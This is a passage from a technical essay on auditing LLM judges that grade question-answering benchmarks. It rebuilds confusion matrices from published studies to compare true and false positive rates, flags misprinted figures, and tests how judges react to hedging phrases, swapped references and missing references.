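Next to this table, they report an accuracy of 92.67%, a precision of 96.45%, a recall of 92.68% and an F1 of 94.53%. These metrics don't include the FPR, which we can calculate from the counts as 7/95, or 7.4%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 4% to 14%. Kappa is 0.83 and J is 0.85. The judge is somewhat strict overall, giving a score of 65.7% compared with the human score of 68.3%.

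The grader's precision would be lower for a weaker system, even with the same TPR and FPR. Some memory systems on AMA-Bench score as low as 12%. If a system truly answered 12% of questions correctly, precision would be 63% instead of the reported 96%.

The rates themselves are less certain to carry over. Zhao and colleagues compared their judge with four others on the same 300 answers, and agreement ranged from 84.7% (with DeepSeek-V3.2) to 92.8% (with GPT-5.4). They take this as evidence that the choice of judge doesn't much affect the ranking of memory systems. But all 300 answers came from GPT-5.2, while most of the memory systems in the benchmark run on Qwen3-32B, the same model as the judge. Labelling a few hundred answers from those systems would show whether the judge is more lenient towards its own model's mistakes.

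## A worked audit on AmbigQA, NQ-Open, HotpotQA and TriviaQA

Few papers print the four counts as Zhao and colleagues do, but for many the counts can be worked out with the arithmetic above. *DAFE*, which Badshah and Sajjad posted in March 2025, gives enough figures to rebuild the tables of seven graders on four benchmarks. Badshah and colleagues published the work that December as *CLEV*, but the figures here come from the March version. Each cell in that version's confusion matrices is a percentage of all answers, so none is a TPR or FPR.

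The seven graders are contains match (which the paper calls exact match), BERTScore with a cutoff of 0.5, and five LLM judges: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B. Each of these five models also wrote 300 answers per benchmark. The main tables give no kappas for DeepSeek-V3's answers, so the rates below cover only the 4,800 labelled answers from the other four models.

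### Rebuilding the tables

Take contains match on Mistral 7B's AmbigQA answers. Annotators marked 49.7% of them correct, the grader accepted 31.0%, and kappa was 0.599. With 300 answers, those percentages can only mean 149 correct and 93 accepted. Chance agreement is then 50.1%, and a kappa of 0.599 implies that grader and annotators agreed on 80.0% of answers, or 240. The number of true positives is (240 − 300 + 149 + 93)/2 = 91, and subtraction gives the rest:

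| | Contains match accepts | Contains match rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 91 | 58 | 149 |
| Truly incorrect | 2 | 149 | 151 |
| Total | 93 | 207 | 300 |

The TPR is 91/149, or 61%, and the FPR is 2/151, or 1%.

There are 112 such tables, one for each combination of seven graders, four answering models and four benchmarks. In 111 of them, the calculated number of true positives is within 0.05 of a whole number, which would be very unlikely if the published scores and kappas did not come from the same data.

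Mistral 7B is the weakest of the four answering models, so it supplies the most wrong answers and the most reliable FPRs. The table shows how many of its correct and wrong answers three of the graders accepted:

| Benchmark | Answers | Contains match | BERTScore at 0.5 | DeepSeek-V3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 149 correct | 91 (61%) | 111 (74%) | 138 (93%) |
| | 151 wrong | 2 (1%) | 74 (49%) | 5 (3%) |
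| HotpotQA | 120 correct | 69 (58%) | 108 (90%) | 112 (93%) |
| | 180 wrong | 2 (1%) | 86 (48%) | 6 (3%) |
| NQ-Open | 138 correct | 66 (48%) | 105 (76%) | 116 (84%) |
| | 162 wrong | 2 (1%) | 75 (46%) | 8 (5%) |
| TriviaQA | 251 correct | 185 (74%) | 244 (97%) | 231 (92%) |
| | 49 wrong | 1 (2%) | 39 (80%) | 3 (6%) |

Contains match almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects between a quarter and a half of the correct ones. BERTScore accepts about half of the wrong answers on three benchmarks and four fifths on TriviaQA. DeepSeek-V3 is much better than either, though it still rejects about one correct answer in six on NQ-Open.

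### All seven graders

Adding up the counts for the four answering models gives more wrong answers per benchmark, especially on TriviaQA, where Llama 3.1 70B got only 16 questions wrong. Each cell shows the TPR followed by the FPR, in percent:

| | AmbigQA | HotpotQA | NQ-Open | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong answers | 750 / 450 | 592 / 608 | 703 / 497 | 1,086 / 114 |
| Contains match | 64 / 1 | 59 / 0 | 48 / 1 | 76 / 2 |
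| BERTScore at 0.5 | 79 / 50 | 90 / 51 | 78 / 46 | 97 / 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 / 2–3 | 93 / 5 | 90 / 8 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 / 2 | 96 / 3 | 91 / 3 | 94 / 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93 / 6 | 95 / 2 | 86 / 5 | 94 / 28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 92 / 3 | 90 / 3 | 89 / 2 | 93 / 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 / 9 | 94 / 3 | 94 / 14 | 90 / 38 |

The judges' TPRs range from 86% to 96%, while their FPRs range from 2% to 38%, with most of the FPR spread on TriviaQA. An auditor who measured only TPR would see little reason to prefer one judge over another.

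Llama 3.1 70B is the best judge overall. It made the fewest errors on NQ-Open and TriviaQA, tied with GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, and made two more errors than DeepSeek-V3 on AmbigQA. Badshah and Sajjad instead single out DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5, reporting macro-F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.98 for them on the three benchmarks other than TriviaQA. But for those benchmarks, their own table lists scores of 0.90 to 0.98 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.86 to 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and 0.92 to 0.98 for Llama.

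Pooling also hides differences between answering models. On NQ-Open, contains match accepted 55% of GPT-3.5's correct answers but 41% of Mixtral's. It scored GPT-3.5 above Llama, 36.3% to 31.7%, although the annotators put Llama slightly ahead, 66.3% to 65.3%. BERTScore's FPR on the same benchmark was 32% for Llama's answers and 61% for GPT-3.5's. Differences in answer length or phrasing could cause this, since both graders compare text, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

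### Shares that hide a high false positive rate

Badshah and Sajjad credit BERTScore with high true positives on TriviaQA and "relatively low false positives (2.0-13.0%)". These percentages are shares of all answers, not of the wrong ones. Mistral got 49 of 300 answers wrong, and BERTScore accepted 39 of those, which is 13% of all answers but a false positive rate of 80%. Llama got 16 wrong, and BERTScore accepted 6, which is 2% of all answers but a false positive rate of 38%.

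They then note that BERTScore's false positives increase on HotpotQA, to between 17.7% and 29.7%. This share increases because HotpotQA has many more wrong answers to accept than TriviaQA, 608 compared with 114. For three of the four answering models, the FPR is lower on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA.

False negatives can make up similar shares of all answers even when the false negative rates differ. Contains match rejected 66 of Llama's correct answers on HotpotQA and 61 on TriviaQA, which is 22% and 20% of all its answers on those datasets. But Llama had 169 correct answers on HotpotQA and 284 on TriviaQA, so the false negative rates are 39% and 21%. The paper reports contains match's false negatives as 17.0% to 34.7% of all answers. As a percentage of correct answers, they range from 20% for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA to 59% for Mixtral on NQ-Open.

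### Why the benchmarks differ

The TPR of contains match depends heavily on how many wordings the answer key includes. It is highest on TriviaQA, which has about 14 accepted strings per question, and lowest on NQ-Open, which has fewer than two. AmbigQA falls in between.

AmbigQA's questions come from NQ-Open, which makes the two benchmarks particularly useful to compare. The same models answered the same kind of questions, but AmbigQA's annotators wrote new references, and the TPR is 64% on AmbigQA and 48% on NQ-Open. Min and colleagues found that for 29.4% of AmbigQA's development questions, the new references did not include the NQ-Open answer. They checked 50 of these questions and judged the AmbigQA answers correct in 92% of them. In those cases, 44% of the disagreements came from annotators marking different stretches of text for the answer, 22% from wrong NQ-Open answers, and 14% from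 answers that change over time. A correct reply can fail to match the NQ-Open reference for any of these reasons.

Contains match does better on HotpotQA than on NQ-Open, even though HotpotQA has only one reference per question, so the number of references can't be the only factor. One possible reason is that HotpotQA's references are often names of people, places or works, which models tend to write in the same way. A short reference like "no" can also appear inside another word, but this risk was small in this sample, with only 2 false positives among 608 wrong answers.

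LLM judges can recognise a paraphrase, so they depend less on the length of the answer key. Four of the five still have their lowest TPR on NQ-Open, but only by a few points, whereas contains match's TPR is 11 to 28 points lower there than on the other datasets. A judge that follows a reference too literally will reject some of the answers that contains match rejects.

The base rate does not change the TPR or FPR of a grader that treats each answer the same way, but it determines how much each rate affects the benchmark score. BERTScore distinguishes correct from incorrect answers less well on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA, with a Youden's J (TPR minus FPR) of 0.31 compared with 0.39. Yet the average score it gave the four models is closer to the annotators' on TriviaQA (93.8% compared with 90.5%) than on HotpotQA (70.5% compared with 49.3%). This is mainly because BERTScore accepts nearly all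 TriviaQA answers, and nearly all of them are correct.

This becomes a serious problem when the models differ in quality. On TriviaQA, the annotators put Mistral 7B at 83.7% and Llama 3.1 70B at 94.7%, a gap of 11 points. BERTScore put them at 94.3% and 94.0%.

### Why kappa falls on TriviaQA

Every judge has a lower kappa on TriviaQA than on the other three benchmarks, whichever model wrote the answers. The rebuilt tables show how much of this comes from the base rate and how much from worse grading. Here is DeepSeek-V3 as the judge of Llama's answers:

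| | NQ-Open | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 66% | 95% |
| Correct answers rejected | 20 of 199 | 23 of 284 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 101 | 3 of 16 |
| Total errors | 28 | 26 |
| Chance agreement | 54% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The judge made slightly fewer errors on TriviaQA, but its kappa was much lower. To isolate the effect of the base rate, we can apply the judge's TPR and FPR from NQ-Open to a benchmark where 95% of answers are correct. Kappa would then be 0.45, close to the 0.46 that Badshah and Sajjad report, so the base rate accounts for the whole fall in this case.

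The same calculation gives a different result for Mistral 7B as the judge of Llama's answers. Its kappa was 0.74 on NQ-Open and 0.30 on TriviaQA. With its NQ-Open TPR and FPR and TriviaQA's base rate, its kappa would be 0.45. The rest of the drop, to 0.30, comes from its TPR falling from 91% to 88% and its FPR rising from 18% to 31%.

The kappa paradox, which Badshah and Sajjad blame for the low kappas on TriviaQA, only partly explains them. All five judges also had their highest pooled FPR on TriviaQA, and the FPR does not depend on the base rate. One possible reason is that the long lists of references confused the judges, as Badshah and Sajjad suspected. Another is that some of the apparent false positives are labelling mistakes, which have a large effect on the FPR when so few answers are wrong.

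Labelling mistakes could account for most of DeepSeek-V3's 12 false positives. Suppose 11 of the 114 answers labelled wrong were really correct, which would require the majority vote to be mistaken on only about 1% of the correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 accepts 93% of correct answers, so it would accept about 10 of these 11. But mistakes on that scale cannot explain Mistral's 43 false positives or GPT-3.5's 32. Rechecking the 114 labels would take one person less than a day and would show how much of the rise is real.

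### Errors that cancel

The paper's first argument for LLM judges is that their overall scores are close to the human score. When Mistral 7B graded its own TriviaQA answers, it gave a score of 85.0%, compared with 83.7% from the annotators. But the rebuilt table shows that it accepted 23 of the 49 wrong answers, an FPR of 47%, and rejected 19 of the 251 correct ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the score is too high by only 4 answers out of 300.

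GPT-3.5 came even closer on Mixtral's AmbigQA answers, with 62.0% compared with 61.7%, although it accepted 16 wrong answers and rejected 15 correct ones.

A judge that accepts half of its own wrong answers may seem to be favouring itself. The full set of TriviaQA counts gives a more mixed picture:

| Judge | Llama's 16 wrong answers | GPT-3.5's 21 | Mixtral's 28 | Mistral's 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
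| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 23 |

Mistral accepted 47% of its own wrong answers and 31% of the other models'. GPT-3.5 accepted 48% of its own and 24% of the others', and Llama accepted 19% and 15%. Mixtral accepted fewer of its own, 11% against 23%. On the other three benchmarks, which have more wrong answers, Mistral accepted 7.5% of its own and 8.4% of the others', and GPT-3.5 accepted a smaller share of its own than of any other model's.

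Self-preference is therefore possible on TriviaQA but doesn't appear to be a general tendency. Ho and colleagues also found no sign of it when the same model answered and judged reading-comprehension questions. Mistral is a lenient judge of TriviaQA answers regardless of their source. It may be especially likely to accept its own wrong answers because it makes the same factual errors when judging, and these counts can't distinguish that from self-preference. Arbitration removed most of the problem, since its kappa and macro-F1 together imply that it accepted 6 of Mistral's 49 wrong answers.

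### Checking the paper against its own figures

The rebuilt tables can also be used to check other numbers in the paper. Only the table for DeepSeek-V3 judging Llama's AmbigQA answers does not come out in whole numbers. Its scores imply 201 correct and 192 accepted answers, and its kappa implies 286 agreements. These figures cannot all be right, because 286 + 201 + 192 − 300 should be twice the number of true positives, but it is 379, which is odd. A difference of one answer, perhaps from a reply that the code could not read, would explain this. There are then 189 or 190 true positives and 2 or 3 false positives, so the pooled table gives a range for that FPR.

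Of the 112 macro-F1 scores for individual graders, 109 match the rebuilt tables to three decimals. The largest discrepancy is the misprint noted earlier, which gives DeepSeek-V3 a score of 0.925 instead of 0.876 for judging Mistral's TriviaQA answers. With the correct score, DeepSeek-V3 is just behind Llama (0.879) on those answers. The misprint makes it look like the best single judge by a wide margin and almost level with arbitration.

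The other two discrepancies are in the row for GPT-3.5's AmbigQA answers. The paper gives macro-F1 scores of 0.792 for contains match and 0.622 for BERTScore, while the rebuilt tables give 0.770 and 0.624. A score of 0.792 is impossible because contains match accepted 149 answers when 215 were correct. Even if all 149 were correct, macro-F1 could be no higher than 0.770. Both printed scores are the same as those for Mistral's AmbigQA answers, so someone probably copied them from Mistral's row.

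The text contains a similar slip. In an appendix, arbitration has a macro-F1 of 0.984 on GPT-3.5's HotpotQA answers, but in the main table that score is for AmbigQA and the HotpotQA score is 0.993.

The ranges that Badshah and Sajjad give for the cells of their confusion matrices can be checked too. The ranges for contains match all agree with the rebuilt tables, as do those for BERTScore on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The exception is BERTScore on NQ-Open:

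| BERTScore on NQ-Open, share of all answers | Stated range | Rebuilt, without Mistral's answers | Rebuilt, with Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 43.3% to 53.0% | 43.3% to 53.0% | 35.0% to 53.0% |
| False positives | 10.7% to 21.0% | 10.7% to 21.0% | 10.7% to 25.0% |

The stated ranges leave out Mistral's answers, on which BERTScore had its lowest true positive rate and its highest false positive rate.

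The researchers counted 11 false positives from contains match in their error analysis. The rebuilt tables also contain 11, which is reassuring. The researchers describe their count as covering all 7,500 answers, but it probably covers only the 4,800 used here. The other 2,700, which involve FreshQA or DeepSeek-V3, add about 609 wrong answers to the 1,669 in the rebuilt tables. At the same FPR, contains match would have accepted about four of these 609, bringing the total to about 15.

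These slips don't change the paper's main finding that LLM judges grade these answers much better than contains match or BERTScore, but they matter to anyone reusing an individual figure, particularly the 0.925.

### A stronger answering model and newer judges

DeepSeek-V3 was the newest of the five answering models, and the judges seem to have graded its answers less well. The paper reports a kappa of 0.467 and a macro-F1 of 72.9% on its AmbigQA answers before arbitration, without naming the judge. Both figures fit Llama 3.1 70B, which accepted 221 answers when 253 were correct. With those counts, a kappa of 0.467 implies 210 true positives and a macro-F1 of 72.9%.

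Llama's TPR on these answers was therefore 210/253, or 83%, and its FPR was 11/47, or 23%. On the other four models' AmbigQA answers, it had a TPR of 94% and an FPR of 2%. Mistral 7B accepted 280 of DeepSeek-V3's answers. Only 253 were correct, so it accepted at least 27 of the 47 wrong ones. Its FPR was therefore at least 57%, compared with 9% on the other models' answers.

It isn't clear why this happened. A stronger model's wrong answers might be harder to spot, but that wouldn't explain why Llama also rejected 43 correct ones. Unreliable labels are unlikely to be the cause, since all three annotators agreed on 99% of these answers. Badshah and Sajjad noticed that their first two judges disagreed more often about DeepSeek-V3's answers but found no strong evidence of a reason. They may have collected or graded these answers differently. An auditor who measured Llama's rates on the four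 older models and assumed they would hold for the fifth would have been badly wrong.

Newer judges should do better than the ones in this study, which all date from 2024 or earlier, but a newer or larger model isn't always a better grader. When Badshah and Sajjad also tried GPT-4o on GPT-3.5's HotpotQA answers, its macro-F1 was 0.946, lower than Llama 3.1 70B's 0.977 and the 0.987 of GPT-3.5 itself. In the more recent check on AMA-Bench, Qwen3-32B judged GPT-5.2's answers with a TPR of 93% and an FPR of 7%. These rates are close to those of the better judges here, although the questions are very different.

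The best judge on one benchmark may also not be the best on the next. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges, including frontier models from April 2026, and some moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. On those benchmarks, judges mostly choose the better of two replies, so rankings could shift less or more in question answering.

Newer answering models make the FPR harder to measure because they give fewer wrong answers. If a current model answered 97% of TriviaQA questions correctly, an auditor would have to label about 3,300 of its answers to get 100 wrong ones. A few hundred might be enough on a benchmark where models make more mistakes.

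## Finding the causes of false positives and false negatives

The TPR and FPR measure how often a grader makes errors, but an auditor who wants to fix the grader also needs to know why it makes them. The auditor can read a sample of errors to identify possible causes, then test each one by changing one thing at a time and checking which of the two rates changes.

### Sampling and reading errors

Badshah and Sajjad read 50 false positives and 50 false negatives from each grader, except for contains match, which had only 11 false positives, so they read all 11. Sampling the two kinds of error separately makes sense because one is often much more common. In the rebuilt tables, contains match has 1,141 false negatives, so a random sample of 100 of its errors would probably include only about one false positive.

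However, the combined sample no longer has the same mix of errors as the grader's output. Suppose a grader makes 120 false negatives and 30 false positives, and the auditor reads 40 of the false negatives and all of the false positives. Bad references caused 10 of the 40 false negatives and 15 of the 30 false positives. Each false negative in the sample stands for three, so bad references account for about 30 + 15 = 45 of the 150 errors, or 30%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 25 out of 70, or 36%.

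Samples of this size give only a rough estimate of each cause's share of the errors. If 10 of 40 errors have the same cause, the 95% interval for its share runs from 14% to 40%, and a cause that never appears among 50 errors could still account for 6% of all errors. Badshah and Sajjad describe the causes they found but don't count how often each occurs, so their analysis is a good list of things to look for but doesn't show which matter most.

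It helps to check every error in the same order, starting with the gold label, then the reference, then the question, and finally the grader. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reprints an EVOUNA example that shows why. The question is "who plays drew's boyfriend on the night shift", and the reference is "Rick", the character's name. The model answered that the boyfriend is Rick Lincoln, played by Luke Macfarlane. The gold label is "incorrect", although Macfarlane is the right actor. Contains match accepts the answer because it includes "Rick", so the audit counts a false positive. The grader's verdict is right, though only by accident, and the errors are in the reference and the label.

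Reading only the grader's errors can also mislead the auditor. If 60% of the false positives are long answers, but 60% of the true negatives are just as long, length probably isn't the cause. The auditor should therefore also read some wrong answers that the grader rejected and some correct ones that it accepted, and suspect a feature only if it is more common among the errors than among the correctly graded answers.

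### Matching rules and similarity scores

Most false negatives from contains match occur because a correct answer is worded differently from the reference. For example, a model writes "School of Medicine at Harvard" when the reference is "Harvard Medical School", or "4 July 1960" when the reference is "July 4, 1960". Synonyms and paraphrases also cause false negatives. These errors are easy to confirm because they disappear when the missing wording is added to the reference list.

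Differences in detail are harder to classify. Badshah and Sajjad give "British writer" in place of "William Shakespeare" as an example of a correct answer that the contains-match metric rejects. But their guidelines didn't allow answers to omit essential information, and this one seems to. If the annotators did accept answers like this, some of the false negatives come from lenient labels.

In the rare false positives from contains match, the answer often contains the reference string but uses it to state a different fact. In one case, the model gave 1944 as the year a war started, while the reference gave 1944 as the year it ended. Other false positives came from incomplete or ambiguous references. No list of aliases can prevent such errors, but they are too rare to matter much.

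BERTScore can produce false positives. It gives a high score to the pair "The Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1919" and "The Treaty of Versailles ended in 1919" because they share almost every word, even though they make different claims.

Badshah and Sajjad also attribute some of BERTScore's false positives to extra text in the answers. This is plausible, but extra text can move the score in either direction. It gives each reference word more possible matches, which tends to raise recall, the part of the score that measures how well the answer covers the reference. It also adds words that have no good match in the reference, which lowers precision. An auditor could test whether extra text is a cause by adding the same harmless background sentence to every wrong answer, scoring the answers again, and checking whether the FPR rises.

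### What goes wrong when a language model judges

Underspecified answers are hard for LLM judges to grade because the right verdict depends on the labelling rules. Thakur and colleagues had annotators reject "December" when the reference was "December 20", but EVOUNA accepts an underspecified answer to a question about when jelly beans became associated with Easter. All three references give the 1930s, and the model's answer, "the early 20th century", is labelled correct. A judge that applied the stricter rule would produce a false negative. Such errors may occur only because the prompt doesn't include the annotators' rule.

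Badshah and Sajjad found that GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B often followed the reference too closely and rejected valid variations in phrasing or detail. The rebuilt tables are consistent with this, since Mixtral had the lowest TPR of the five judges on AmbigQA and HotpotQA, and GPT-3.5 had the lowest on NQ-Open.

A judge can also reject an answer for an invented reason. One question asked which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. GPT-3.5 answered "Hermann Müller", which matched the reference. Mistral 7B rejected it, with the explanation that Müller was the chancellor and Gustav Stresemann was the foreign minister who signed. Müller was foreign minister in 1919 and became chancellor later. When Mistral 7B answered the same question, it named Matthias Erzberger, so its explanation as a judge didn't match its own answer. An auditor who sorted errors by the judge's stated reasons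 would have learned little from this one. It is safer to compare the answer with the reference before reading the explanation.

Another explanation, from Llama 3.1 70B, contradicts itself. A HotpotQA question asks which comic book was also written by the writer of *Crossed*. The reference is *Preacher*, and GPT-3.5 answered *The Boys*. Garth Ennis wrote all three. The judge rejected *The Boys*, then described *Preacher* as another series by Ennis. The verdict follows the reference, but the answer is correct. The underlying fault is that the question has several right answers and only one reference.

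Some errors seem to involve outdated facts. For a question about the last game between the New England Patriots and the Miami Dolphins, the reference answer was November 24, 2024, and the answer being graded was January 1, 2023. The judge accepted the answer and stated that it matched the information provided. Badshah and Sajjad attribute errors like this to the judges' poor grasp of recent events. However, the prompt contained the reference date, so the judge could have rejected the answer just by comparing the two dates.

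### Adding expressions of doubt

Examples like these can suggest a cause but can't prove it. A better test is to change one feature of the answers that should have no effect on correctness, grade them again and compare the verdicts. The gold labels stay the same, so any change in the TPR or FPR comes from the edit or from random variation between runs.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I cannot say for certain" affect how judges grade an answer. To build the benchmark, EMBER, the researchers had GPT-4o insert the phrases into answers from EVOUNA without changing the content, then checked the results by hand. The table covers GPT-4's answers to 500 questions from Natural Questions; 394 of the answers were correct and 106 were incorrect. All the judges were given the reference answer.

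| Judge | TPR, original | TPR, with doubt | FPR, original | FPR, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.4% | 53.6% | 53.8% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.1% | 86.5% | 33.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 70.3% | 15.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.5% | 81.0% | 13.2% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 13.2% |

The true and false positive rates both fell for every judge. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on incorrect answers rose from 46.2% to 84.9%, but only because it rejected far more answers, both correct and incorrect. Its ability to tell the two apart barely changed (Youden's J was 0.38 before and 0.39 after). The expressions of doubt therefore acted like a higher cutoff on a similarity score. The score Llama 3 8B gave GPT-4 dropped from 83% to 45%, while human graders gave GPT-4 79%.

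Counting changes in both directions helps when effects are smaller. After the edit, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 17 correct answers it had previously accepted and accepted 3 it had previously rejected. If the edit had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. When the researchers inserted expressions of confidence instead, the split was 8 to 5, which could easily be due to chance.

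Some of the inserted phrases might change an answer's meaning. "Seems unlikely", which made up about 7% of the expressions of doubt, could turn an answer into a denial, and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", another 10%, resembles a refusal. But the edits hardly affected people. When the researchers gave 100 of the answers to human judges, accuracy was 87.3% on the originals and 87.0% on the versions with doubt. The edits therefore probably did change the automatic graders' verdicts for the wrong reason.

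These judges are all from 2024 or earlier, and a current one may do better. Repeating the test on an existing labelled set takes little work, and it's worth doing if any of the answering models tend to hedge.

### Swapping the reference

A second kind of test changes the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow the reference when it contradicts what they learned in training. They took questions from NQ-Open and three other datasets, replaced each reference with a false one, and generated two sentence-length answers to each question, one stating the original reference and the other the false one.

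For example, the question "who is mowgli's main enemy in the jungle book" has the original reference "Shere Khan" and the swapped reference "Bing Russell". Two references and two answers make four pairings. An answer is labeled correct if it agrees with the reference in the prompt, and incorrect otherwise. The researchers therefore get equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers without a human vote on the labels, though they checked the pairings by hand.

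A random swap replaces the reference with one of the same type from another question in the same dataset, such as a person with another person or a number with another number. The table gives the share of answers that five judges accepted after random swaps on NQ-Open.

| Reference in the prompt | Answer | Correct label | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | GPT-5 |
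|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct | 99.4% | 94.5% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect | 25.9% | 8.3% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 7.4% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct | 54.3% | 26.8% | 50.6% | 98.2% | 98.7% |

Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 97.6% with the original references to 64.2% with swapped references. About two thirds of the drop came from rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference, which lowered its TPR from 99.4% to 54.3%. The rest came from accepting the original answer even though it contradicted the swapped reference.

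GPT-5's accuracy fell much less, from 98.4% to 95.7%. It still accepted nearly every answer that matched the swapped reference, and most of its extra errors were instead false positives, where it accepted the original answer. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B shows the same pattern, while the non-reasoning version behaves more like Llama. Models trained to reason before they respond seem to be much better at following an absurd reference, but they sometimes still accept the true answer.

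Several other results suggest that the judges' own knowledge causes these errors. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own mistaken answer as the swapped reference, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared, so the judges can do the task when the reference matches the answer they would have given. Accuracy also fell less on questions about fast-changing facts, where a judge is less likely to have a firm answer. It fell more when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. More explicit instructions to follow the reference reduced the loss for GPT-4o but did not eliminate it.

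Random swaps, such as naming the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, exaggerate the practical risk because wrong references in real benchmarks are usually more plausible. Lee and colleagues also tested plausible swaps, such as replacing the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. On NQ-Open, these swaps lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy only from 96.3% to 92.8%, and GPT-5's from 99.5% to 98.3%.

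### Is it wrong to override a false reference?

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should apply the reference it receives, regardless of what it has learned elsewhere. By that standard, a judge that rejects "Bing Russell" as Mowgli's enemy produces a false negative. But if the aim is to measure how often a model's answers are true, the judge is right to reject the answer because the reference is wrong. Which standard applies depends on whether the annotators labelled answers against the reference or researched the facts.

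A judge that always trusted its own answer over the reference would reject many answers that deserve credit. Min and colleagues' comparison of AmbigQA with NQ-Open implies that roughly 6% of NQ-Open's references are wrong, though this estimate is based on only about ten cases. In Lee and colleagues' sample, GPT-5's own answer disagreed with the original reference on 351 of 1,000 NQ-Open questions. Wrong references can explain only a minority of these disagreements. Many of the others probably involve ambiguous questions or facts that have changed, and in some GPT-5 is mistaken.

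*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judging 624 answers against the references wrongly accepted only 5 but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. An answer that matches a reference is therefore nearly always right, but one that doesn't match may still be true. The paper also identifies 26 EVOUNA answers that the dataset labels incorrect but the paper's annotators considered factually correct. Judges that had only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also received retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

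This suggests accepting answers that match the reference and looking up the facts for those that don't. If looking up facts is too expensive, the judge can grade strictly against the reference and add a separate flag when the reference seems wrong. A person can then research the flagged questions and correct the answer key for every model at once. Letting the judge silently override the reference is worse, because it may do so for one model's answer and not for another's.

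### Removing the reference

The most drastic test is to take the reference away. Badshah and Sajjad ran four of their judges without it and found that macro-F1 fell sharply on three of the four benchmarks. These are averages over the four judges and four answering models:

| Benchmark | Macro-F1 with the reference | Macro-F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA | 0.95 | 0.58 |
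| NQ-Open | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The study also reports the share of answers that each judge accepted without the reference, which is enough to rebuild the two-by-two tables and see which kind of error increased. For Mistral 7B's answers, the TPR and FPR of two judges were as follows:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B, with reference | Llama 3.1 70B, without | GPT-3.5, with reference | GPT-3.5, without |
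|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 91% / 2% | 85% / 38% | 93% / 3% | 95% / 63% |
| HotpotQA | 95% / 2% | 87% / 49% | 92% / 2% | 93% / 77% |
| NQ-Open | 86% / 1% | 92% / 56% | 88% / 5% | 96% / 77% |
| TriviaQA | 94% / 14% | 94% / 12% | 94% / 16% | 93% / 20% |

Removing the reference answer worsens grading almost entirely by raising the FPR. On NQ-Open, GPT-3.5 accepted 8 of Mistral's 162 wrong answers with the reference and 125 without it. Its TPR also rose slightly, because a judge that accepts most wrong answers rarely rejects a correct one.

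The TriviaQA prompts that were meant to omit the reference may still have contained it by mistake. Removing the reference changed the share of accepted answers by no more than 2 percentage points on TriviaQA in any of the 16 combinations of judge and answering model, but by at least 14 points on NQ-Open. A prompt error seems more likely than judges answering trivia questions from memory, because Mistral 7B accepted 22 of its own 49 wrong TriviaQA answers without the reference and 23 with it. On NQ-Open, removing the reference raised the number of its own wrong answers it accepted from 18 to 142 out of 162. The near-constant scores on TriviaQA are therefore weak evidence that a judge can do without references there.

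More recently, Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and also found that, without a reference, the judges tended to give credit for incorrect answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. Human labels for part of the data showed that these changes were generally improvements. Kranti and Vajjala recommend checking a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

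One likely cause of grading errors is that the judge can't answer the question correctly itself. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that, on difficult business and finance questions, judges without a correct reference agreed closely with human experts only when the judges could answer the question correctly themselves. Expert-written references largely solved the problem. An auditor can test for this by having the judge answer the benchmark's questions first, then calculating its FPR separately for the questions it got right and wrong. A large difference means that the judge is relying on its own knowledge.

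A stronger judge may reject more answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about solar cell research, for example asking for the median efficiency of a group of devices. They calculated the reference answers from 45,441 device records, so a program could label all 4,530 answers as correct or incorrect without human annotators. About 20% were correct.

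| Judge | TPR / FPR with the reference | TPR / FPR without it |
|---|---|---|
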